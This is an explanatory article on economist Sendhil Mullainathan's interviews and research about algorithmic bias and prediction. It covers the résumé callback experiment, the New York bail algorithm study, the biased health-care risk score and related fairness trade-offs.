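# Sendhil Mullainathan's interviews on algorithms, bias and prediction

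## Who Mullainathan is and where he has explained his views

Sendhil Mullainathan is an India-born behavioural economist who studies how people make decisions and whether algorithms could help them decide better. Behavioural economics brings psychology into the study of economic choices. In most of his work, an algorithm is a rule that a computer works out from past cases, and machine learning is the set of methods for working out such rules. He is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), jointly in economics and in electrical engineering and computer science. He taught at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business until 2024.

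Since 2019 he has argued in interviews and lectures that the public worry about biased algorithms is only partly justified. He thinks algorithms can do real harm, mainly when their builders choose the wrong target for them. But the people who now make the same decisions are biased too, and he thinks their bias is harder to find and much harder to fix.

### From mathematics to machine learning

Mullainathan spent his early childhood in a village in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, and moved to Los Angeles at about seven. When he was ten, his father, who was not yet a US citizen, lost his job as an aerospace engineer because of a new security-clearance rule. Mullainathan told Simison (2025), who profiled him in *The AI Economist* for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that he "became obsessed with the unemployment thing", and that academic tenure appealed to him because nobody could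 take the job away. At Cornell he studied mathematics, computer science and economics. He then won a place in MIT's doctoral programme in computer science, put it off for a year to try economics at Harvard, and stayed there until he finished his doctorate in 1998.

Mullainathan was drawn to economics by what its mathematics got wrong. "The math is elegant," he says in MIT's *The sweet taste of a new idea* (2025), but it fails because "people are weird and complicated and interesting." Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics who later won the Nobel prize, advised him to establish himself in standard economics first because the new field was so marginal. He mostly ignored this advice. He taught at MIT from 1998 to 2004, won a MacArthur Foundation grant at 29, and showed with the economist Marianne Bertrand that chief executives' pay rises and falls with luck, such as changes in the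 oil price. With the psychologist Eldar Shafir he wrote *Scarcity* (2013), on how a shortage of money or time reduces people's capacity to think. In one study from that period, sugarcane farmers scored markedly higher on intelligence tests after receiving their harvest money than before it, when they were short of money.

He finished the book in 2012 and, as he told Simison, "woke up on a Tuesday morning with nothing to do". He picked machine learning partly because hardly anyone outside computer science was excited about it, and he prefers subjects far from where other economists are working. Much of what he discusses in interviews comes from two later studies, one of New York judges who decide whether to jail people before trial and one of an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. He spent six years at Chicago and returned to MIT in 2024 because he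 wanted to be somewhere strong in both computer science and behavioural economics. There he leads the Bike Shop, an initiative to build what he calls "bicycles for the mind", algorithms that extend what people can do.

### The résumé experiment

Mullainathan distrusted human judgment before he became interested in algorithms. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a lecture at the University of Chicago's law school, Mullainathan (2019) went back to one of his first projects to explain where he was "coming from". The lesson he took from it was that "human bias is rampant."

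*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) was a field experiment that tested whether employers treat Black and White job applicants differently when nothing else about them differs. Ordinary survey data cannot settle this, because an employer sees things about an applicant that a researcher does not. Earlier investigators had sent matched pairs of Black and White actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. Using résumés instead of actors avoids both problems.

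Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They moved the Boston résumés to Chicago and the Chicago résumés to Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. The stronger résumés showed slightly more experience and fewer employment gaps, and the researchers added extras to them, such as a certificate, a foreign language or an honour.

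To choose the names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They excluded Maurice and Jerome because many people did not associate them with African-Americans, even though both names are distinctively African-American in the birth records.

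Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and the team randomly chose which one in each pair carried an African-American-sounding name. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, so the researchers could count who got a call or an e-mail offering an interview.

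| Résumés sent | Callbacks, White-sounding names | Callbacks, African-American-sounding names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |

Applicants named Emily or Greg needed about ten applications to get one callback, while those named Lakisha or Jamal needed about fifteen. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight more years of experience. The ratio was nearly the same in both cities, and the gap was no smaller among employers who advertised themselves as equal-opportunity employers. The gap was least certain for women applying for sales jobs, where callback rates were 8.37% for White-sounding names and 6.83% for Black-sounding names, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

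The lower two rows of the table show that the callback gap was wider among stronger résumés (4.1 percentage points) than among weaker ones (2.3). This surprised the researchers, since one might expect a good résumé to reassure a doubtful employer and so help Black applicants most. The result is less certain than the main one. If each résumé counts as an independent draw, the 1.8-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could well be noise, while the overall gap is far too large for chance. When Bertrand and Mullainathan sorted the résumés by statistically predicted callback instead, applicants with African-American-sounding names did gain clearly from better credentials, but less than the others did.

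In the lecture, Mullainathan gave 8.5% and 6.19% as the headline callback rates, but those are the rates for the weaker résumés alone. The "50% more" he then cited is correct for the full sample. He also suggested that the gap would make spells of unemployment between a third and a half longer for Black workers. But in the original paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that they could not translate callbacks into differences in hiring or pay because they never observed a job offer.

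The researchers considered whether the names signalled poverty rather than race, and gave two reasons to doubt it. A first name's callback rate had little to do with the average education of mothers who chose that name. A good address also helped applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names about equally. If employers had read "Lakisha" mainly as a sign of a poor background, a wealthy postcode should have helped the applicants with Black-sounding names more. The researchers also considered whether firms were trying to interview a fixed share of Black candidates and already had plenty. That would not explain why the callback gap was just as wide in managerial jobs, for which few Black candidates apply.

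Neither reply is conclusive, but together they make race the most natural explanation. The employers' reasoning is less clear. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic theories of discrimination, whether based on prejudice or on guesses about productivity, fitted the results as a whole poorly.

For 83% of the advertisements, no résumé got a callback, so the experiment could not show whether those employers had a preference. Of the other employers, 111 favoured the White-sounding names, 46 favoured the African-American-sounding ones and 63 treated the two groups alike. Each employer received at most four résumés, so some of those differences must be luck, and the experiment cannot identify which employers discriminated. It establishes a large average bias in one kind of decision, in two cities, at the start of the 2000s. For the wider claim that bias is "rampant", Mullainathan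 relies on other work, including an experiment in which researchers sold iPods on eBay and varied only the colour of the hand holding the device in the photograph. He needed separate studies to find out whether judges and doctors err in comparable ways.

### Interviews and lectures

The record since 2019 is scattered over magazines and podcasts, and the interviewers did not all come to talk about algorithms.

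- August 2019: Chicago Booth Review's *Sendhil Mullainathan Says AI Can Counter Human Biases* is a short interview, only three questions long, in the business school's own magazine. The subject is whether AI can make decisions fairer.
- July 2021: Steven Levitt, the Chicago economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, gave him two episodes of a podcast of long personal conversations. Levitt reissued the first in August 2024, as People I (Mostly) Admire's *Sendhil Mullainathan Thinks Messing Around Is the Best Use of Your Time* (2024).
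- December 2023: Bethany McLean and Luigi Zingales, the hosts of Capitalisn't, in *Who Controls AI?* (2023), asked him how society should govern AI. OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2025 they reissued the conversation with fresh commentary, as Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025).
- March 2024: Luttrell, in *Being a Social Science Maverick with Sendhil Mullainathan*, an episode of the podcast Opinion Science, covered AI, economics and racial bias, including the résumé experiment. Luttrell had first approached him for a series on the history of behavioural economics.
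- August 2024: he appeared on Before AGI, a podcast whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
- November 2025: Simison published the IMF magazine profile, which mixes biography with his hopes for AI as a scientific tool.

The closest thing to an interview in 2026 is a panel on jobs at MIT's AI and Society Forum on 12 May. Daniel (2026) reported a few of Mullainathan's remarks in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, including that work is entering "a period of high variance".

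The Levitt episodes are the best known of these but, judging by their published notes, the least useful on algorithms. Freakonomics describes the first as a conversation about play, the benefits of change and why people remember so little of what they read. The second covers scarcity, how to find ideas and why machines are not competition for human intelligence, which is the only topic that bears directly on AI. None of the six works on the reading list for the first episode's 2024 reissue concerns algorithms.

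His fullest explanations come in two lectures, the law school talk of 22 March 2019 and a talk at Chicago Booth in 2022. In the first, he worked through the résumé, bail and health studies in turn and then took questions. In both lectures he shows the graphs and explains how he reached his conclusions, which he tends simply to state in interviews.

### Training data, labels, proxies and risk scores

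Four terms recur throughout this material, and they are easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose a hospital has a nurse who can give extra attention to a few patients, and it wants an algorithm to help choose them. The hospital has complete records for three past patients, and two new patients are waiting.

| Patient | Age | Chronic illnesses | Hospital visits last year | Spending in the following year |
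|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71 | 4 | 3 | $18,000 |
| Ben | 48 | 1 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Carla | 70 | 4 | 1 | $7,000 |
| Dev (new) | 69 | 4 | 2 | unknown; predicted $12,000 |
| Eva (new) | 52 | 1 | 1 | unknown; predicted $4,000 |

The rows for Ana, Ben and Carla are the training data, the past cases from which the algorithm learns. A real system would need many thousands of them. The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that the algorithm is trained to predict. The algorithm looks for a rule that predicts the label from the middle columns as accurately as possible, then applies that rule to Dev and Eva, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The result is a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance or size of an outcome. Dev's score of $12,000 is higher than Eva's $4,000, so Dev gets the nurse.

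The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicts spending, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for sickness. Spending is a reasonable choice because sick people tend to cost more. But Carla cost $11,000 less than Ana despite having the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because she lives far from a clinic or cannot take time off work. An algorithm that forecast spending perfectly would still rank Carla far below Ana. More data of the same kind would not help, because the problem is the choice of spending as the label.

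Mullainathan told the lawyers, "Health is not a variable." People talk in concepts such as health or merit, but an algorithm can predict only a particular column in a particular data set. He argued that until someone names that column, they have told you nothing about what the algorithm does. This is also why he thinks economists can contribute to computer science. He told Simison that building an algorithm means setting the "mushy, qualitative weirdness of life" against a rigid formalism, and that economists have long practice at this.

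The same terms apply to the résumé experiment. A firm could train an algorithm on those 4,870 résumés, with the callback as the label, and treat callbacks as a proxy for how well an applicant would do the job. If the names stayed in the data, the algorithm would learn to rank Emily above Lakisha, and the ranking would be correct as a forecast of what employers do. In the 2019 interview with Chicago Booth Review, Mullainathan defended algorithms on the ground that they "tend not to add their own biases" and mostly reflect what is in the data, which in this case would include the employers' bias.

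## 2015 to 2019: Decisions that depend on a prediction

Mullainathan's case for algorithms concerns one kind of decision, which he and three co-authors described four years before the law school lecture. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compared two people thinking about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires knowing only how likely rain is. A prediction policy problem is a decision like the second, which depends on forecasting an outcome rather than knowing what causes it. The four argued that economists had neglected such decisions and that machine learning is well suited to them.

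They separated the two cases with a formula. Let $X_0$ be the choice, $Y$ the outcome, and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff from the two together. A change in the choice then changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction term is the direct value of the choice, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella, for example, is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine. The causation term is the effect of the choice on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so their causation term is zero. The prediction term is zero for a rain dance, because the dance itself does not keep anyone dry. Many real decisions involve both terms.

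The standard statistical tools of economics are built for the causation term. Suppose a regression estimates the effect of one factor as 1, give or take 0.001, and of another as 4, give or take 10. Its forecast will be $x_1 + 4x_2$, although the 4 is mostly noise. Shrinking the 4 towards zero makes it a biased estimate of the second factor's effect but will probably improve the forecast. Machine learning does this systematically by penalising complicated rules and choosing the size of penalty that gives the best forecasts on data held back from the fitting. The resulting coefficients, however, are a poor guide to causes.

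Their worked example was hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues took the records of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, fitted a model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, about 44% died in that period according to the paper's table, though its text gives 56%. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, which would make the causation term nonzero.

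They also simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at medium risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, more than three for every futile operation avoided. A forecast cannot determine whether that is a good exchange.

### Why bail and not parole

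In the 2019 lecture, Mullainathan added the condition that one variable in the data must capture nearly everything the decision is meant to achieve. He thinks bail meets this condition. By law, an American judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial considers the risk that the person will not return to court and, in some states, the risk to public safety. Guilt and just punishment are decided later. Parole looks similar but does not meet the condition, because the chance that a prisoner will reoffend is "one tiny input into a much bigger calculus."

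Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call the resulting error omitted payoff bias, which occurs when the builder of an algorithm acts as if the predicted outcome were all that mattered. They also apply the point to sentencing, where judges weigh remorse, personal culpability and what the offender deserves as well. Some of Mullainathan's own examples don't meet the test. He lists college admission as a prediction policy problem, but few colleges choose a class to maximise a single measured outcome.

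Even bail takes some care to fit the umbrella pattern, since jailing people changes what they do. It fits when $Y$ is defined as what a defendant would do if released. The judge must forecast this, like the rain in the umbrella case, and jailing the defendant does not change it.

However, a reminder, help with transport or treatment for addiction could turn a likely absentee into someone who comes to court. A system that only sorts people by risk treats their behaviour as fixed, and choosing what help to offer is again a causal question. This is a serious objection to building policy around prediction, and Ludwig and Mullainathan accept a version of it. They complain that justice agencies often allocate social programmes by predicted risk of crime when they should estimate who would benefit.

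### The New York bail study

Mullainathan says that American police make about 12 million arrests a year, and that within about a day a judge decides whether the arrested person goes home or waits in jail. The wait averages two to three months in most places and nine to twelve in some, and a week in jail is usually enough for someone to lose their job. But a person the judge releases may commit a murder or a rape.

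With Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, appeared as a working paper in 2017 and in a journal in 2018. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict failure to appear. The algorithm used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

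The researchers and Mullainathan use "crime" as shorthand for missing a court date. The headline "crime rate" of 11.3% is the share of all defendants who were released and then missed a hearing. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the algorithm also did better than the judges on re-arrest and violent offences, but the best-known figures are about missed court dates.

The algorithm gives each defendant a risk score, and defendants could be released in order from the lowest score to the highest. As the release rate rises, the number of missed hearings rises from zero, slowly at first and then faster as riskier people go free. The result is a curve, and Mullainathan stresses that choosing a point on it is a moral decision for society.

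The judges released about 74% of defendants, and their rate of missed court appearances, 11.3%, lies well above the curve. If the algorithm released the same proportion, 24.7% fewer defendants would miss court. If it instead released people until the rate reached 11.3%, the number in jail would fall by 41.9%. A city could have either gain in full or part of each, but not both in full. Ludwig likes to compare the 41.9% reduction with closing Rikers Island, New York's huge jail complex, in July.

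### Outcomes that nobody sees

The simulation has no data on whether jailed defendants would have come back to court, because they were never released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible only for the cases that an earlier human decision let through. It is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, since the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records.

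Differences between judges partly solve this problem. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth, although chance largely determined which judge heard which case.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge releases 80. An algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 people free in each group. Because all of them were actually released, the court knows whether each of them missed court. If fewer people did so in the lenient judge's remaining 80 than in the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that such tests confirm that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges do.

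But the method works only for jailing more people. Both headline gains require releasing some defendants whom the judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate those defendants' outcomes from released people with similar recorded characteristics. So the evidence that the algorithm ranks people better than judges do is stronger than the evidence for the exact figures of 24.7% and 41.9%.

Later work on New York's judges reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. His estimate doesn't show how many of the other judges a machine could beat.

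### Race and the release rate

Mullainathan thinks people who hear about the bail study should start by asking who is in jail now, whereas most ask whether the algorithm would treat Black defendants worse. He puts the minority share of the Rikers population at 85%, so a large cut in the number of people jailed would mostly benefit minorities, even if their share of the jail population changed. They would get this benefit only if the city used the better predictions to release more people, rather than to reduce missed hearings while jailing as many people as before.

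He also argues that equal treatment can be built in at little cost. The published study compares several rules that all release the same proportion of defendants as the judges did:

| Who decides | Defendants who miss court | Change from judges | Black share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 11.3% | – | 57.3% |
| Algorithm, by risk alone | 8.5% | −24.7% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates for all races | 8.7% | −23.0% | 48.8% |

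Ranking defendants by risk alone would make the jail population slightly more Black than it was under the judges' decisions. Mullainathan responds that the algorithm had been designed only to predict, not to be fair. When the researchers required equal release rates across races, the Black share of those jailed fell to match the Black share of all defendants, and most of the gain remained. He explains that judges jail many minority defendants "for no particular good reason," so releasing them does little harm.

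The simulation supports his arithmetic, but the legal question is harder because equal release rates generally require a different risk threshold for each race. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that laws written to address discrimination by humans prohibit some designs that would make algorithms fairer.

There is also more than one kind of equality. Suppose a risk tool grades people "high" or "low". In both of two groups, 60% of those graded high and 20% of those graded low would miss court, so a grade means the same thing for everyone. In one group of 1,000 people, the tool grades 500 as high, including 200 of the 600 who would return to court, an error rate of 33%. In the other group of 1,000, it grades only 200 as high, including 80 of the 720 who would return, an error rate of 11%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that no imperfect forecast can avoid this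 conflict between equal meaning and equal error rates when the groups' underlying rates differ.

It also happened with real data in *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), where researchers tested a risk tool that was about equally accurate across racial groups overall but more likely to misclassify Black defendants as high-risk than white or Hispanic ones. Mullainathan told the lawyers that algorithms make people say openly what they would rather leave vague: "How much equity? At what price?"

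### Arrests as a record of crime

Mullainathan himself raised another objection, that an algorithm learns partly from past arrests, which reflect police bias. In the bail study, that bias affects the defendant's record but not the outcome the algorithm predicts, since police do not decide who turns up in court.

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that knowing a defendant's race could help an algorithm. If half of a city's arrests of minority residents were false and none of its arrests of white residents were, an algorithm given defendants' race could learn that a past arrest predicts less about a minority defendant, and discount it. Without that information, it would have to give every past arrest the same weight.

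The remedy requires an outcome that is not distorted in the same way. If the label is re-arrest and the police keep making false arrests, each new false arrest will look like a correct prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore also suggest using convictions, or serious offences, where officers may have less discretion. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions for this reason and accepts that crimes which never lead to a conviction drop out of the data.

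### Judges with a risk score in front of them

The bail study simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. Real courts use decision aids that advise judges but leave the decision to them, and these tools have a poor record. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that many are no more accurate than people or have no effect on what happens to defendants. They blame "shoddy construction" rather than machine learning itself. Builders ignore omitted payoffs and selective labels, and buyers cannot tell. No regulator requires the tools to pass the kind of trial required for a new medicine.

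They raise another difficulty that better statistics alone will not remove. An algorithm is trained on far more cases than any judge has seen, but the judge may know things about a defendant that are missing from the algorithm's data. This extra information sometimes justifies overruling the algorithm and sometimes only misleads the judge. Getting judges to follow the algorithm as often as possible is therefore the wrong goal, and nobody yet knows how to teach them when to trust themselves.

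New York shows how much the human step matters. In November 2019 the city's courts replaced a tool in use since 2003 with a new release assessment that the University of Chicago Crime Lab, one of Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centres, helped build.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommends release | 31.7% | 41.1% |
| New tool recommends release | 83.9% | 83.5% |
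| Judges release, with new tool (2019–20) | 69.4% | 72.0% |

The new tool almost eliminated the racial gap in recommendations, but the judges' decisions restored part of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan present the tool as proof that fairness can be designed into an algorithm, and for recommendations it is. But the huge rise in recommended releases partly reflects where the city set the threshold. The comparison also omits what judges were doing just before the change, so it cannot show whether the tool got anyone out of jail.

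Studies elsewhere give reason for doubt. Megan Stevenson found that within a few years of Kentucky introducing a risk tool, judges' decisions had drifted back to their old pattern. She and Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges did respond to risk scores but neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell. One reason was that the tool counted youth as a risk, while judges often treated it as a reason for mercy. This is the omitted payoff problem, and Mullainathan would expect it in this kind of decision.

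Algorithms have had disappointing results in bail too. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) praises Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for better ways to evaluate AI advice under selective labels. They applied their methods to a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score and found that the score's recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that the score alone did worse than the judge. This is evidence against a general rule that algorithms beat judges at bail, but not against the New York finding, which came from a different algorithm.

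The most detailed evidence on overruling algorithms favours the algorithm, with an important exception. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and often overrode it. They compared each judge's misconduct rate (missed hearings and new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants, so that a judge's strictness or leniency didn't affect the comparison. To estimate the missing outcomes for defendants who were detained, they looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges with similar cases, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. Several ways of making this estimate gave similar results.

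On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing at random. But one in ten did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

These better judges had about the same experience and politics as the rest and overrode the score about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they set money bail, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and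 the better ones to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

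## 2019 to 2022: How algorithms become biased and how they can be repaired

The bail algorithm had a good label, because a missed court date is close to what New York law told judges to prevent, but Mullainathan's main example of a biased algorithm had a poor one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which he wrote with Obermeyer, Powers and one other colleague, was published in October 2019. It examined a risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and found label bias, which is error that arises because the label misstates the thing of interest by more for one group than for another. The score predicted medical spending, which understates illness more for Black patients than for White ones.

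### How the health score chose patients

Care coordination programmes give extra help to people with several chronic illnesses, who are often in hospital and cost the most to treat. A patient might get a phone number for someone who knows the case and can say whether to come in or just adjust a dose. Dedicated nurses and extra appointments are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year.

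The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what each patient would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

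To look for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether Black and White patients with the same score $R$ went on to have the same average outcome $Y$:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, but Black patients were in worse health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score. The difference in diabetes severity alone implies a difference in death rates of about 30%.

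Black patients' medical care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also keep Black patients from care. They cite an experiment in Oakland in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

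An invented example shows how this produces the gap in health. Frank and George each have four chronic illnesses, and each illness adds about $2,000 to a patient's yearly bills. Frank sees specialists regularly, and his care cost $10,000 last year. George works shifts and misses appointments, and his care cost $8,200. The algorithm predicts that next year's spending will match last year's, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, so only Frank gets a nurse. George would qualify only if he developed a fifth illness, which would raise his costs to $10,200. Patients like George have five illnesses when they enter the programme, while patients like Frank have four. Leaving the men's race out of the data would change nothing, because their past spending already reflects the difference in care.

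### What a different label would change

The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation. The researchers took White patients above the 97th percentile and swapped them for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (In his lecture that March, Mullainathan had given a preliminary figure of about 36%.)

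This measures the size of the disparity, but a repaired algorithm would not necessarily reach 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no algorithm has in advance, and it never added sick White patients from below the line. A second experiment is a better guide to what a repaired algorithm would do. The researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label, then looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

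| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The three algorithms differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

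Even a perfect forecast of illness would leave open the causal question of which patients would benefit most from a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume it is those with the greatest needs. If that is wrong, the programme needs to estimate who would benefit. Justice agencies face the same difficulty when they allocate help by predicted risk.

### Asking what the spreadsheet held

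Mullainathan turned this diagnosis into a general test in his 2022 talk, reproduced in *Using A.I. for Good While Avoiding the Bad* (Hale, 2022). He told his audience they could ignore the code and picture the data as a spreadsheet, like the invented table of Ana, Ben and Carla's hospital records. He said the big innovation is that a column can now hold an X-ray or a doctor's notes. Otherwise, he said, AI is "just people correlating Y with X", and there was no artificial general intelligence.

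So Mullainathan recommends asking which variable the algorithm learned to predict, which inputs it used, and which cases it learned from. The fault in the health score was the variable it learned to predict, which was cost.

His example of bad inputs came from a friend at Google. Around 2016 or 2017, a team there built a model that seemed to detect disease in X-rays as well as doctors did. The friend examined which parts of the images the model relied on and found that they were pen marks. People had marked the diseased areas on the X-rays, and the model had learned to find the ink. It would have been useless on unmarked X-rays.

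Mullainathan's example of an algorithm trained on the wrong cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. A Chinese version had chatted with millions of people for about a year without trouble. Within hours of its release, Tay was posting that the Holocaust was made up. In Mullainathan's account, the cases in Tay's training data were private conversations with friendly users, while many Twitter users were trying to make it look bad.

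He thinks medicine is repeating this mistake on a large scale. He cited a 2020 study that found the data behind American medical algorithms came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with 39% from California. Much of it also comes from academic medical centres, which do not treat patients the way ordinary hospitals do. He and his colleagues started a project called Nightingale to provide more varied health data.

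The three questions are useful, but he oversold them when he said that all the problems of AI come from the answers. For the Google model, the answers would have been that it predicted disease from X-rays of real patients, which sounds fine. Finding the pen marks took an expert with specialised tools.

The questions also apply to his own projects. He and Obermeyer matched heart recordings from about 400,000 people to death certificates, to predict who would die suddenly from cardiac arrest. That label does not depend on how often someone had seen a doctor. He was also training an algorithm to recognise domestic abuse from X-rays of injuries, with labels taken from police reports and from cases where women were found dead or seriously abused. If an abused woman never went to the police, her injuries could therefore be labelled as accidental. If some groups of women report abuse less often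 than others, the algorithm will have label bias too.

### Human bias and machine bias

In 2019 Mullainathan was already arguing that people are more biased than algorithms. Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?* (2023) contains a longer version of the 2019 interview, in which he describes a sports scout judging a player. The scout looks at the player's statistics, then adds intuition, which brings in stereotypes. An algorithm reproduces any bias in the statistics but doesn't add the bias that comes from intuition. He concluded that hiring and criminal justice, where people worry most about biased algorithms, are also where algorithms could remove the most bias.

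Mullainathan doesn't expect anyone to find unbiased data. He compares bias to fraud, which people running a good accounting system never assume they have eliminated. He thinks people who build algorithms should keep asking how the outcome they measure differs from the one they want, and whether the algorithm's choices differ between groups for a good reason.

The argument about layers works only if the label records something other than a human judgment. Mullainathan had made this point in his law school lecture. Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm that was biased against women, and he inferred from news reports that it had learned to predict what recruiters would do with a résumé, including the effects of their prejudices. He compared this to training an automated baseball umpire on human umpires' past calls instead of on where the ball went.

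By this standard, bail suits algorithms much better than hiring does. The outcome in bail is whether a released defendant comes back to court, which the judge doesn't decide. In hiring, managers choose whom to interview and usually also rate the people they hired. An employer who wants an algorithm to reduce bias first needs a measure of good work that doesn't depend on those managers.

Mullainathan also objected to treating Amazon's decision as a victory, because the company still had the hiring process the algorithm had learned from. He said in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* that when an algorithm turns out to be biased, "we should even be more worried" about human decisions.

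The health study offers a small test of whether people add bias, since doctors had the final say on many patients. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the doctors added no visible bias against Black patients at this step, contrary to what the scout example would suggest. But they also did little to correct the score's bias, since choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

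### Easier to find and easier to fix

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a *New York Times* column from December 2019, Mullainathan compared the health study with the résumé experiment. Finding bias among employers had taken months of fake applications, and the results still did not show which firms were at fault. Finding it in the health score was a statistical exercise, like querying the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times about what it would do with a patient. He wrote that training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best, while software can be updated.

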